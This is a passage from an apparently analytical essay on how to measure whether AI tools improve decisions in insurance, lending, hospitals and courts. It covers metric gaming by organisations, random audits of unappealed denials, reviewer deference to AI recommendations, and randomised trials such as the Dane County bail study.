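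HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026, reports that naviHealth handled half of all requests for nursing-facility admission. It denied 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent where insurers decided for themselves and 9 per cent at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed, close to the 95 per cent for all appealed nursing-facility denials. NaviHealth's higher denial rate might be a more meaningful difference, if its patients were similar to everyone else's. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, quotes reporting by the news site STAT that naviHealth uses AI to examine people's care needs, but the inspector general does not attribute the denials to AI.

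The inspector general was worried about the 82 per cent of nursing-facility denials that nobody appealed. The report recommends that Medicare regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor. These data would show where denials are concentrated, but not which are wrong.

### Ways to lower the rate

Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 denials in the invented example are wrongful, and that 80 of those 300 patients are among the 100 who appeal. The insurer can change its overturn rate in several ways without changing how it decides requests, or by giving up on deciding them at all:

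| What the insurer does | Cases the reviewer decides | Overturned | Overturn rate | Wrongful denials left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets every appeal run | 100 | 80 | 80% | 220 |
| Makes appealing harder, and weak cases drop out first | 50 | 45 | 90% | 255 |
| Makes appealing harder, and ill patients with strong cases drop out first | 50 | 30 | 60% | 270 |
| Settles 60 strong cases before a ruling | 40 | 20 | 50% | 220, and 60 more only partly paid |
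| Concedes all 80 strong cases | 20 | 0 | 0% | 220 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | None | 0, but it pays for 700 invalid requests |

Making appeals harder can raise or lower the rate, depending on who gives up, but here it always reduces the number of reversals. Appeals can be slow and expensive even when no one intends them to be. AHCA/NCAL, a trade group for nursing homes, cites the inspector general's finding that patients who appealed over nursing facilities typically waited six days for a decision, and that 17 per cent waited ten days or more. Many were in hospital while they waited and may have been paying a daily charge.

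An insurer can also try to keep a decision out of the appeals system. The agency that runs Medicare announced a rule to close what it called appeals loopholes (CMS, 2025). According to a summary by the Society of Gynecologic Oncology (SGO, 2025), patients can appeal any adverse coverage decision, whenever the insurer makes it, and the insurer must notify both patient and provider.

Settling or conceding early keeps strong appeals from reaching the independent reviewer. In the invented example, an insurer that conceded its 80 losing cases would have a perfect record with the reviewer. Patients get everything they asked for after a concession but perhaps only part of it after a settlement. Neither helps the 220 people who never appealed. KFF suggests that Medicare Advantage insurers may reverse denials early because losing before the independent reviewer would lower their star rating. These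 ratings help patients compare plans and also determine bonus payments, according to CMS (2026).

The agency will remove the measures of independent appeal rulings, timely appeals and complaints from the 2029 star ratings. *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2027 and Certain Contract Year 2026 Policy* (2026), the Pharmacy Quality Alliance's summary of the new rule, reports the agency's view that the measures it is removing are duplicative, no longer distinguish between plans or have "topped out", meaning that nearly every plan does very well. Insurers may have achieved those scores by making better decisions or by conceding the cases they would have lost.

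The agency will still publish the figures, but they will no longer affect bonuses. This should help to show whether insurers had been conceding to protect their ratings. If they had, they should now concede less often on first appeal, and the independent reviewers should overturn more of the denials that reach them. Patients might be worse off, because some who would have won quickly would have to wait for the independent review.

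A more sophisticated version is to predict who will appeal and approve those requests at the start. In December 2022, a group of UnitedHealthcare employees met to discuss using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal. An email gave the aim as "making the correct decision early in the process", but the subcommittee's staff suspected that the effort targeted denials likely to be appealed rather than wrongful denials in general. The documents show that the company explored the idea, but the staff do not report that it used such a system.

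If the insurer in the example could perfectly predict which denials would be overturned on appeal, and approved those 80 claims instead, its overturn rate would drop from 80 per cent to zero. The share of its denials that were wrongful would fall only from 30 to 24 per cent (220 out of 920). The 80 patients would be better off, but the lower overturn rate would reflect the insurer's skill at predicting who will appeal.

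Denials can also become easier to defend without becoming more accurate. In 2019 a lead medical director at Humana recommended changes to denial templates that would help the company "to uphold a denial on appeal". Clearer reasons may reflect more careful decisions or just better drafting, and a reviewer who relies heavily on the insurer's account of a case will struggle to tell which.

Approving everything would eliminate reversals, since patients don't appeal against approvals. An insurer spending its own money is unlikely to go that far, but a claims team with a bonus for a low overturn rate might approve too readily.

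### Sampling the decisions nobody appealed

An organisation can repair the measure by having an independent reviewer examine a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. In the example, 220 of the 900 unappealed denials are wrongful, so a sample of 100 would contain about 24. The estimate is then

wrongful denials = overturned + unappealed × share wrongful in the sample

= 80 + 900 × 0.24 = 296

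The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 225 to 370. That is wide, but much narrower than the range of 80 to 980 from the appeals alone. If the reviewer examined 300 denials and found 72 wrongful, the range would shrink to about 260 to 330.

The insurer must not choose the sample or know in advance which denials will be in it, because it could then take more care over those files or tidy them up. Cases it settles or concedes must also stay in the count, and the reviewer must decide whether the original denial was wrong. It is simpler to draw the sample from all 1,000 original denials, whatever happened to them afterwards. The estimate is then slightly less precise, but the insurer can no longer change it by making appeals harder or conceding early.

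To judge a decision fairly, the reviewer also needs to see the file as it stood on the day of the decision. Documents that arrived later should affect whether the patient gets the treatment, but not whether the first decision is judged reasonable. The reviewer should not know how the patient fared afterwards, since knowing the outcome biases people's judgment of the decision. If the review finds a wrongful denial, the insurer should correct it, as it would after an appeal.

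The reviewer needs to sample approvals too, or a team could still improve its figures by approving everything. Insurers already have a reason to look for wrongful approvals. CVS tested a model that automatically approved hospital and other inpatient admissions, and counted an approval as a mistake if its own staff thought the request should have been refused. The mistake rate was 1.5 per cent at one setting of the model and 2.1 per cent at another. CVS calculated that the difference would cost it more than $8 million over nearly half a million requests. Patients bear most of the harm from a wrongful denial, so insurers have much less reason to look for those.

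To measure AI's effect, the board also needs the same kind of sample from comparable decisions made without AI, reviewed by people applying the same standard.

### Reviewers who consult the same AI

Reviewers will miss errors even in a well-drawn sample if they follow the AI system that produced them. Suppose the system recommended all 300 wrongful denials, and that a reviewer working alone would recognise 90 per cent of them. If the reviewers are then shown the system's recommendations and accept half of them without checking, they will find 135 wrongful denials instead of 270. A board comparing this year's review with last year's would think the insurer had halved its errors. If the reviewers accepted every recommendation, the error rate would appear to be zero.

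This can happen even when people don't see a recommendation. UnitedHealthcare's committee approved software that pointed clinicians to "significant sources of primary evidence", saving six to ten minutes per request. According to the committee's minutes, the software was never a valid basis for approving or denying a case. But if such software overlooks a nurse's note about a patient's falls, the clinician who decides the case and the reviewer who checks the decision may both miss the note, even though each reached an independent conclusion from the evidence they saw.

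The Michigan figures suggest that some human involvement is not enough. Staff had a part in more than 22,000 of the fraud findings, and 44 per cent of those were still wrong. Staff may have handled different cases from the ones MiDAS decided alone, so their involvement may not explain the lower error rate. The Senate staff also worried that human involvement was not enough, and recommended stronger rules to keep predictive software from unduly influencing the doctors and nurses who review requests.

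Reviewers who check a sample should therefore read the original files without the AI system's recommendation, summary or highlighted passages. This is slower, but they need to read only a few hundred files. An organisation that wants its reviewers to use AI can first measure how far they defer to it. To do this, it shows the recommendation to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and has both halves review the same files. If reviewers who don't see the recommendation judge 27 per cent of the denials wrongful, and those who see it judge only 14 per cent wrongful, the recommendation is changing the verdicts. Someone then has to reread the files on which the two halves disagree, because the AI system may have been right about some of them.

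## Results recorded by outsiders

Some results can be recorded without anyone judging the decision that led to them, such as when a registrar records a death, a borrower stops paying or a customer returns a pair of shoes. An organisation would usually have to commit fraud to change such records, and other people hold copies of them.

An organisation can still influence results that outsiders record. It can choose easier cases, describe its cases differently, delay a result until after the count, or move the harm to where nobody records it. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that advises surgeons whom to operate on, and deaths after surgery fall by a third. The surgeons may be choosing the patients who will benefit most, or turning away anyone who might die.

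### Choosing easier cases

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart-bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but only using what was in the records. A surgeon who examines a patient knows more than that, and can improve his rate by refusing patients who are sicker than their records show.

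Early studies, mostly from New York, credited these "report cards" with a dramatic improvement in care. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) pointed out that those studies covered only patients a surgeon had agreed to operate on. So they also followed elderly Medicare patients who had had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Nearly all heart-attack patients who survive long enough are admitted to hospital, so surgeons can't choose who belongs to this group. The researchers used a difference-in-differences design to compare New York and Pennsylvania with the other states from 1987 to 1994, drawing on records of nearly 1.8 million heart-attack patients and almost a million bypass patients.

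| Effect of report cards, in percentage points | Patients who had a bypass | All heart-attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| Died within a year | −1.2 | +0.45 (not significant) |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure within a year | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.5 |

Deaths among all heart-attack patients did not fall after report cards were introduced, and more patients came back with heart failure, although the results of the operations alone would suggest that report cards had saved lives. Surgeons did more bypasses, but all the extra operations went to patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients returned with heart failure about 2 percentage points more often, from a base of 9.4 per cent. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypasses.

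Some of the reshuffling was probably useful, since the sickest heart-attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues caution that they measured only the first few years in two states, and that report cards could bring large benefits later. But their comparison shows how to protect a death rate from this kind of gaming: the hospital with the AI system should count deaths among everyone who arrived with the condition, including those it sent away without surgery.

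American mortgage lenders did the opposite of the surgeons and accepted people who were worse risks than their files suggested. From the late 1990s they increasingly sold their subprime loans (loans to people with weak credit histories) to investors, a practice called securitisation. The investors saw a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value, but not whether the borrower's job was secure, which a loan officer could learn by asking.

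*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines securitised subprime loans from 1997 to 2006. As securitisation spread, lenders came to set interest rates using only the characteristics they reported to investors, ignoring other information about the risk. According to an earlier version of the paper (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009), a statistical model fitted to loans from the period of low securitisation predicted too few defaults later on. The errors were concentrated among borrowers with little documentation, low credit scores or large loans relative to the value of the house, for whom a loan officer's knowledge mattered most.

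An invented example shows how the default rate for a credit score can change even when every score is correct. Suppose half the applicants with a certain score have secure jobs and a 6 per cent chance of defaulting, and the other half have insecure jobs and a 20 per cent chance. As long as loan officers turn away the second half, the recorded default rate for this score is 6 per cent. Once the officers stop asking about jobs and lend to both groups, the rate rises to 13 per cent. Rajan told the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* that when incentives change, the link between the data and the outcomes they predict changes too.

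Securitisation can't be the whole explanation, since default models have also failed when lenders sold hardly any loans to private investors. But the mechanism matters for a lender that trains an AI system on its old loans. The system learns from borrowers whom loan officers screened, and may predict their defaults very well. If the lender then dismisses the officers because the system is accurate, it removes the screening on which that accuracy depended, and will discover the problem only when the new loans go bad.

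### Describing the cases differently

Medicare penalises hospitals when too many patients return within 30 days of going home. The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which dates from 2010, initially covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Penalties began in October 2012 at up to 1 per cent of a hospital's Medicare payments, and later rose to as much as 3 per cent. A hospital can hardly hide a readmission, because it sends Medicare a bill for it. But Medicare compares the number of readmissions with what it would expect for patients that ill, and hospitals and doctors supply the diagnoses behind that expectation. In simplified form,

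adjusted rate = average rate × (actual rate ÷ expected rate)

Suppose a hospital's actual and expected rates both equal the average rate of 20 per cent. If doctors start to record more of their patients' existing illnesses, the expected rate might rise to 22 per cent. The adjusted rate then falls to 18.2 per cent, although just as many patients return.

Adjusted readmission rates fell after 2010, and University of Michigan researchers attributed 63 per cent of the reduction to the way hospitals coded diagnoses. The university's *Hospital readmission reduction* reports that the number of secondary diagnoses rose by 39 per cent at hospitals subject to the readmission penalties and by 20 per cent at other hospitals. The researchers could not tell how much of the increase was gaming, because hospitals may have recorded too few illnesses before the programme.

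A change in Medicare's claims format accounted for much of the decline in readmissions credited to its programme to reduce them. In January 2011 Medicare moved to a new electronic format with room for 25 diagnosis codes instead of nine or ten. *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019) found that 81 per cent of admissions in November 2010 had filled the old form with nine or ten codes. Two months later, 70 per cent had eleven or more. When Ody and colleagues ignored every code after the ninth, the extra yearly decline in readmissions after the programme's announcement shrank by 48 per cent, from 1.04 to 0.54 percentage points. They also compared the decline with that for patients or hospitals outside the programme, allowing for different starting rates, and found no significant difference. Either the programme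 had no effect, or it reduced readmissions everywhere by about half as much as people had thought.

Ody and colleagues also explain why deliberate gaming would have been difficult. Medicare's estimate of how ill a patient was relied mainly on claims from the previous year, and excluded many diagnoses that appeared only at the current admission. To inflate the estimate, a hospital would have had to exaggerate a patient's illnesses before the heart attack that led to her admission.

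*Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* (Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) studied 48 million hospital stays using regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden break on the date a rule changes. The number of other conditions recorded per patient rose by 18 per cent on 1 January 2011, when the new form took effect, while patients' ages showed no such break. The rise was about the same for diagnoses that the readmissions programme targeted and for those it didn't, which points to the form rather than the penalties as the cause.

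A second change looks more like a response to incentives. After hospitals qualified for government payments for using electronic records, the number of conditions they recorded rose for the targeted diagnoses and fell very slightly for the others. The longer lists still contained some useful information. Sukul and colleagues found that recorded conditions improved a model's predictions of readmission slightly more after each of the two changes than before. Better records can therefore make a hospital's trend over time misleading, even if every entry is true.

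A hospital can also move a patient out of a measure. *Changes in coding of pneumonia and impact on the hospital readmission reduction* (2019) describes two definitions of pneumonia. The readmission programme used the narrow one until October 2015, and it covered about 2.3 million hospital stays between 2008 and 2015. The broader definition that replaced it added certain cases of sepsis and of pneumonia caused by inhaled food or fluid, and would have covered 3.6 million stays over the same period. Under the narrow definition, a doctor who recorded sepsis as the main diagnosis for a very ill pneumonia patient removed that patient from the hospital's pneumonia figures, intentionally or not.

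AI now affects these records directly. Many American doctors use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a supplier's report that one health system in Virginia recorded 14 per cent more diagnoses per visit of the kind used in risk adjustment. In a study of a Texas cancer practice, the average rose from 3.0 to 4.1 diagnoses per visit. Dai and colleagues note that busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions, so a scribe may simply record what they used to miss. But if a hospital introduced a scribe and an AI system for discharge decisions in the same year, its adjusted readmissions could fall because of the scribe alone.

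Neutral accounts of whether AI scribes exaggerate are hard to find. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* followed six health systems that had announced they were using the tools. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new patients' visits billed at the two highest levels of complexity rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. Trilliant Health, a data company, thinks fraud unlikely, but its study had no comparison group, and the billing rules changed in 2021. ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement* reports that an insurers' association found more maternity patients diagnosed with severe anaemia but not given the transfusions that usually go with it. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association replies that insurers are the ones with a record of inflating diagnoses. Insurers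 and hospitals both have money at stake.

Comparing diagnoses with treatments is still a good idea, because a hospital is less likely to give an unnecessary transfusion than to add an unnecessary code. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the signed notes with the audio, but GAO, the US government's audit office, notes that some tools may not keep recordings. A hospital can also follow Ody and colleagues and adjust its results using only information it recorded in the same way before and after the AI arrived.

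### Shifting the date

Most measures count only what happens within a set period, so a unit can improve its score by delaying a bad result until the period has ended. Under a 30-day rule, a patient who returns on the 31st day does not count as a readmission. In New York and Pennsylvania, under 5 per cent of heart-attack patients had a bypass within a day of admission, and report cards reduced that share by about 0.8 percentage points. Dranove and colleagues think the delay arose because selecting and redirecting patients takes time, but delay also keeps patients who die while waiting for surgery out of a surgeon's death rate.

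A lender can temporarily improve its default rate just by growing. In an invented example, loans last two years, and 6 per cent of them default, always in the second year. A lender that makes 1,000 loans a year has 2,000 on its books and 60 defaults a year, a rate of 3 per cent. It then buys an AI system and raises its lending to 3,000 loans a year. In the first year after the change, it still has 60 defaults, but among 4,000 loans, so the rate halves to 1.5 per cent. If 9 per cent of the new loans default, the rate will rise to 4.5 per cent the following year. By then, the lending director may have received a bonus and the supplier a renewed contract.

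The lender can avoid this by following each year's loans as a group for the same length of time. It would then compare second-year defaults on the AI-assisted loans with second-year defaults on earlier ones. But the board has to wait two years for an answer, and the supplier may have replaced the AI system by then.

### Moving the harm

Report cards on bypass surgery recorded only the deaths of people who had surgery, so they didn't cover harm to patients whom surgeons turned away. Readmission rates have a similar gap, because a hospital can treat a returning patient in the emergency department, or keep her overnight "for observation", without formally admitting her. Medicare's payment advisers found no material increase in either practice, according to a passage quoted by 3M, which sells coding software to hospitals.

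Some patients who should have gone back to hospital may have died instead. A patient who dies at home within 30 days of discharge has not been readmitted, so her death improves the hospital's figures. NATAP (2018) quotes a researcher on a study of Medicare patients, who estimated that the programme may have led to 10,000 additional deaths from heart failure and pneumonia in the five years after its announcement. He said that this would be true only if the programme had caused the rise in mortality, and that finding out would require further research.

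Registries that follow the person rather than the organisation can close part of this gap. A death register includes patients whom the hospital refused to admit. A credit bureau, which collects repayment records from many lenders, can show whether applicants whom a bank's AI system rejected later defaulted elsewhere. Those records are imperfect evidence of whether the applicants would have repaid the bank, because another lender may have charged them more.

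### Satellites and air monitors

An instrument can sometimes replace the people who report a result. Governments publish their own figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, and have reasons to exaggerate its growth. Officials may also be afraid to report bad news. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that the Soviet Union executed the civil servants in charge of its 1937 census because their findings were unsatisfactory.

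*Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, by Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, presents a method of estimating growth from the light that satellites record at night, since richer places generally use more light. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, used the same kind of data to look for exaggeration. He measured how much a country's reported GDP rises when its lights become brighter, and compared autocracies with democracies. In an invented example, a 10 per cent increase in light might go with a 3 per cent increase in reported GDP in democracies and a 4 per cent increase in autocracies. The extra percentage point could be exaggeration, or it could reflect a real difference in how autocracies use electricity.

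Martinez found such a gap, and it remained when he allowed for many other differences between countries. His results suggest that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so a true rate of 4 per cent would appear as 5.4 per cent in the official figures. The gap also widened when governments had more reason to exaggerate. The working-paper version, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), gives years of low growth and the run-up to elections as examples. The real relationship between light and output seems unlikely to change at just those times.

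In an interview with the University of Chicago, Martinez said that autocracies did not inflate their trade figures, which other countries can check against their own. The exaggeration was concentrated in public investment and government consumption, for which no outsider holds a matching record. An organisation can likewise give more weight to figures that outsiders also record. An insurer's repair costs, for example, should match the invoices of the garages that did the work.

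Night lights resist manipulation because a government can't edit a foreign satellite's data, and because nobody was rewarding governments for brighter lights when the satellites took the readings. If aid payments came to depend on brightness, a government could leave its street lamps on. The measure is also imprecise. Henderson and colleagues found that even for countries with poor national accounts, the best estimate of growth gives roughly equal weight to lights and official figures. Chan and co-authors report in a working paper that democracies, as well as dictatorships, overstate growth, and that an overstatement of about 1 per cent tends to precede a rise of 0.5 per cent in support for the government.

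China's automation of its air-pollution monitors came closer to a direct test. Local officials, whose careers depended partly on air quality, had previously been involved in producing the figures. Greenstone and co-authors (2022) compared readings from just before and just after each city automated its monitors. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of particles in the air, rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. Cities switched on different dates, and the air is unlikely to have become dirtier in each of them on the day of the switch. As with Medicare's new claims form, the sudden break shows a change in the record rather than in the conditions it described.

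Automation prevented officials from altering the readings, but they could still affect the air that reached the monitor by spraying water nearby or interfering with the intake. In 2017 a court in Xi'an convicted officials who had stuffed cotton gauze into the samplers. Whoever chooses where to put an instrument also has a lot of influence over its results. If a factory uses vibration sensors on its pumps to judge an AI maintenance planner, the maintenance team should not decide which pumps get sensors.

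### Why profits can't settle it

Profit includes every kind of gain and loss that reaches the accounts, and it is hard to fake for long. A company can record next year's sales early, but it then has fewer to record next year. Over the company's life, its total profit must equal the cash it received minus the cash it paid out, excluding what its owners put in or took out. Banks keep their own records of that cash.

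The trouble is that so many other things affect profit. Suppose researchers could give an AI system to n randomly chosen firms and withhold it from another n. If profit growth varies between firms with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of size δ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting δ equal to 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

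n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

The figures in this table are invented, except that the last row uses the contested claims from the insurance example at the start.

| Result | Spread (σ) | Effect of AI (δ) | Number needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit growth | 50 points | 2 points | 10,000 firms |
| Profit growth, after allowing for each firm's history | 20 points | 2 points | 1,600 firms |
| Contested claims that the insurer wins | 42 points | 5 points | 1,100 claims |

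Individual claims vary almost as much as firms' profits do. The last comparison is still feasible because the AI system's effect is larger when measured close to the decision, and because one insurer can have thousands of claims but only one profit figure a year. If that figure moved up and down by 10 points a year for unrelated reasons, the insurer would need 400 years of accounts before the purchase and another 400 after it to detect a 2-point effect.

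Share prices are available much sooner, but they include investors' guesses about the future. If a company's shares rise by 3 per cent when it announces an AI system, investors probably expect higher profits. But they haven't seen any of the decisions, and they may expect the profits to come from dismissing staff rather than from better decisions.

Studies of actual adopters fit this pessimistic view. Rice and Guerrini studied more than 13,000 listed companies, yet their estimate of the gain in adopters' revenue per employee was only marginally significant. Adopters' employment also grew more slowly, so part of that gain could have come from dividing revenue by fewer employees.

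A larger sample wouldn't help if better firms adopt AI first. Suppose half of all firms are well run and have profit margins of 15 per cent, the rest have margins of 5 per cent, and AI has no effect on either. If 60 per cent of the well-run firms adopt it and only 20 per cent of the others do, adopters will have an average margin of 12.5 per cent and non-adopters 8.3 per cent. With 10,000 firms in each group, researchers would measure this 4-point gap precisely but could still wrongly attribute it to AI. Comparing growth instead of levels removes a constant gap, but well-run firms may also grow faster.

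In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians in one organisation, the health system of the University of California, San Francisco. The 698 physicians who took up an AI scribe went on to bill 1.81 more relative value units a week than the others, worth about $3,044 a year per physician. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week, and insurers did not deny a larger share of their claims.

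The adopters' billing had followed the same trend as other physicians' before they took up the tool, so they were unlikely to have been pulling ahead already. But physicians chose when to start, and some may have started just as they planned to take on more patients. Assigning early access by lottery would have removed that doubt. The health system would still have needed to find out whether the extra billing came from more care, more accurate records or exaggerated ones, which Holmgren and colleagues could not determine.

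## Randomly assigning AI assistance

When a computer decides at random which physicians, branches or claims get AI assistance, the assisted and unassisted groups differ only by chance in everything else, such as how good their managers are and how hard their cases are. A well-run insurer makes good decisions in both groups, so its general quality cancels out when the board subtracts one group's results from the other's. The difference is AI's effect plus some chance error. The board can estimate this error and can reduce it by adding cases.

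Without a control group, the group that does not get the AI, a board may credit the AI with gains that would have happened anyway. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues followed 640 small-business owners in Kenya from May to November 2023. They gave 322 of them, chosen at random, an assistant built on the language model GPT-4 that answered business questions over WhatsApp. These owners' average monthly profit rose by 37 per cent, from 19,010 Kenyan shillings to 25,987, and a supplier could have advertised that rise as the assistant's effect. But profit in the control group also rose, by 28 per cent, and the researchers could not distinguish the assistant's average effect on revenue and profit from zero.

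The average combined different results for weaker and stronger businesses. Owners whose businesses started below the median did nearly 10 per cent worse with the assistant, while those above it may have gained more than 15 per cent. After a correction for testing several hypotheses, the loss was statistically significant and the gain fell just short of significance. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which advice the owners chose to follow.

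The owners reported their own profits in surveys, so the figures are not an external signal. They are still fairly believable, because owners who wanted to please the researchers would probably not have invented losses. About 97 per cent of owners completed every survey, and the rate was almost the same across groups.

### Error rates that nobody can observe

Profit can be measured for every business, whichever group it is in. For many other decisions, the outcome needed to judge them is not observed. A judge who holds an arrestee in jail, for example, never learns how he would have behaved if released. This is the problem of selective labels, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that random assignment gets around much of it.

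A judge can err by releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime or by detaining someone who would not have. Suppose a judge decides 2,000 cases (the figures are invented), and a computer randomly picks 1,000 in which she will see an AI recommendation. She makes the final decision in every case.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 720 |
| Released and committed a crime | 105 | 100 |
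| Released and behaved | 595 | 620 |
| Held, but would have behaved | Unknown | Unknown, but 25 fewer |

The last row follows from the random assignment. Apart from chance, both groups contain the same number of people who would behave if released. The judge released 25 more of them in the AI group, so she must have held 25 fewer. The change in her errors is therefore

(100 − 105) − (620 − 595) = −30

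or 3 percentage points fewer errors with AI. Every number in this sum comes from people she released.

Nobody can work out either error rate on its own. Without AI, the judge may have been wrong in anywhere from 13 to 40.5 per cent of cases, depending on how many of the people she held would have behaved if released. With AI, the range is 10 to 37.5 per cent. Whatever the true rates are, the rate with AI is 3 percentage points lower than the rate without it.

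With 1,000 cases in each group, the standard error of the 3-point difference is also about 3 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. The court would need about 8,000 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of this size.

The calculation also treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. In this example AI reduces both, so the conclusion would be the same however they were weighted. But suppose the judge had released 760 people with AI's help, of whom 135 committed crimes. She would have held 30 fewer people needlessly and released 30 more who committed crimes, and the overall error rate would not have changed. Someone who thinks a crime is worse than a needless detention would say that AI had done harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues allow for this by multiplying needless detentions by a weight, which the user of the method has to choose.

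The method requires single-blinding, which here means that the arrestee does not know whether the judge saw a recommendation. If the judge told him that a computer had rated him dangerous, he might behave better out of fear. The AI group would then have fewer crimes for a reason unrelated to whom the judge released. Similarly, an insurer or a bank would have to send the same letters to customers in both groups.

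The method has two further limits. It counts holding someone as correct if he would have offended on release, even if he offends anyway. It also works only where one of the two choices always reveals whether it was correct. A lender meets this condition, because every borrower either repays or defaults. Paying an insurance claim doesn't reveal whether the claim was honest, so an insurer would have to investigate a random sample of paid claims in both groups.

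### The Dane County bail trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment is a scoring formula, much simpler than a language model. It uses an arrestee's age and criminal history, but not race or sex, to score the risk that he will miss a court date, commit a crime or commit a violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge can require cash bail or accept a "signature bond", which lets the arrestee go without depositing money.

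A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). According to Raji and Liu's *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), the trial had only one judge, who saw the recommendation on even-numbered cases. This table is calculated from case counts in an earlier version of the main paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024).

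| | Recommendation withheld (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge required cash bail when the formula recommended it | 43% | 52% |

Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so the judge was evidently paying attention to it. But the judge's decisions did not become significantly more accurate. The published version reports this for new crimes, and the 2024 version reports the same for missed court dates and violent crimes. Agreement with an AI system, like a usage count, is therefore a poor measure of the system's value, because it can rise when the judge drops sound objections as well as when the judge corrects mistakes.

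"Not significantly more accurate" is compatible with a modest benefit. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise, but a rough calculation from the published figures puts the margin of error at about 7 percentage points either way, so a real improvement of 3 points could have gone undetected. The analysis also covers only about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. They present it as an illustration of the method, and the final results are still to come.

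They also asked whether the formula would have done better on its own, although no group in the trial worked that way. The judge did not see the recommendation in 943 cases. In 195 of them, the judge accepted a signature bond where the formula would have required cash bail, and the arrestees' later records show which decision was right. In another 89, the judge required cash bail where the formula would not have, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond. The best case for the formula is that all 89 would have behaved, and the worst is that none would. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow this range by combining data from both groups in the trial.

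Even with this uncertainty, the formula on its own would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. The evidence favours the judge if an unnecessary bail requirement is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime. At the lower weights tested, the evidence favours neither the judge nor the formula. The open-source language model Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge, but it dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to current models.

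### Outcomes that participants don't write

The judge in Dane County could not edit the records of new arrests. Other trials vary widely in how easily participants could manipulate the measured outcomes, and some do not test AI.

*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, summarises an experiment by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning with 515 start-ups. All got access to leading AI models, credits to pay for using them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. The group that studied the cases found 44 per cent more uses for AI, was 18 per cent more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

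Both groups had AI, so this experiment tests guidance on where to use it. The gains were concentrated among the most successful firms, and an average can depend heavily on a few such firms. For example, if 250 start-ups earned $10,000 each and five of them then earned an extra $450,000 each, the average would rise to 1.9 times its old level. If founders supplied the revenue figures, they may have exaggerated them to impress the organisers of the ten-week programme. Customer payments are harder to invent than uses for AI, though, and bank statements could confirm them.

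In an online shop, customers make the decisions that count, and they have no stake in an experiment's result. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven randomised experiments at a large international retail platform between September 2023 and June 2024, some with tens of millions of users or products. The effect on sales ranged from undetectable in advertising to a 16.3 per cent increase from a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase. Better search results and product descriptions typically raised sales by 2 to 3 per cent.

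Fang and colleagues checked whether the platform had sold more by persuading people to buy things they didn't want. Neither returns nor customer ratings got worse, and returns are fairly direct evidence about the decision to buy. The 16.3 per cent comes from an experiment whose control group had no live help before buying, so a shop that already employs people to answer questions should expect a smaller gain.

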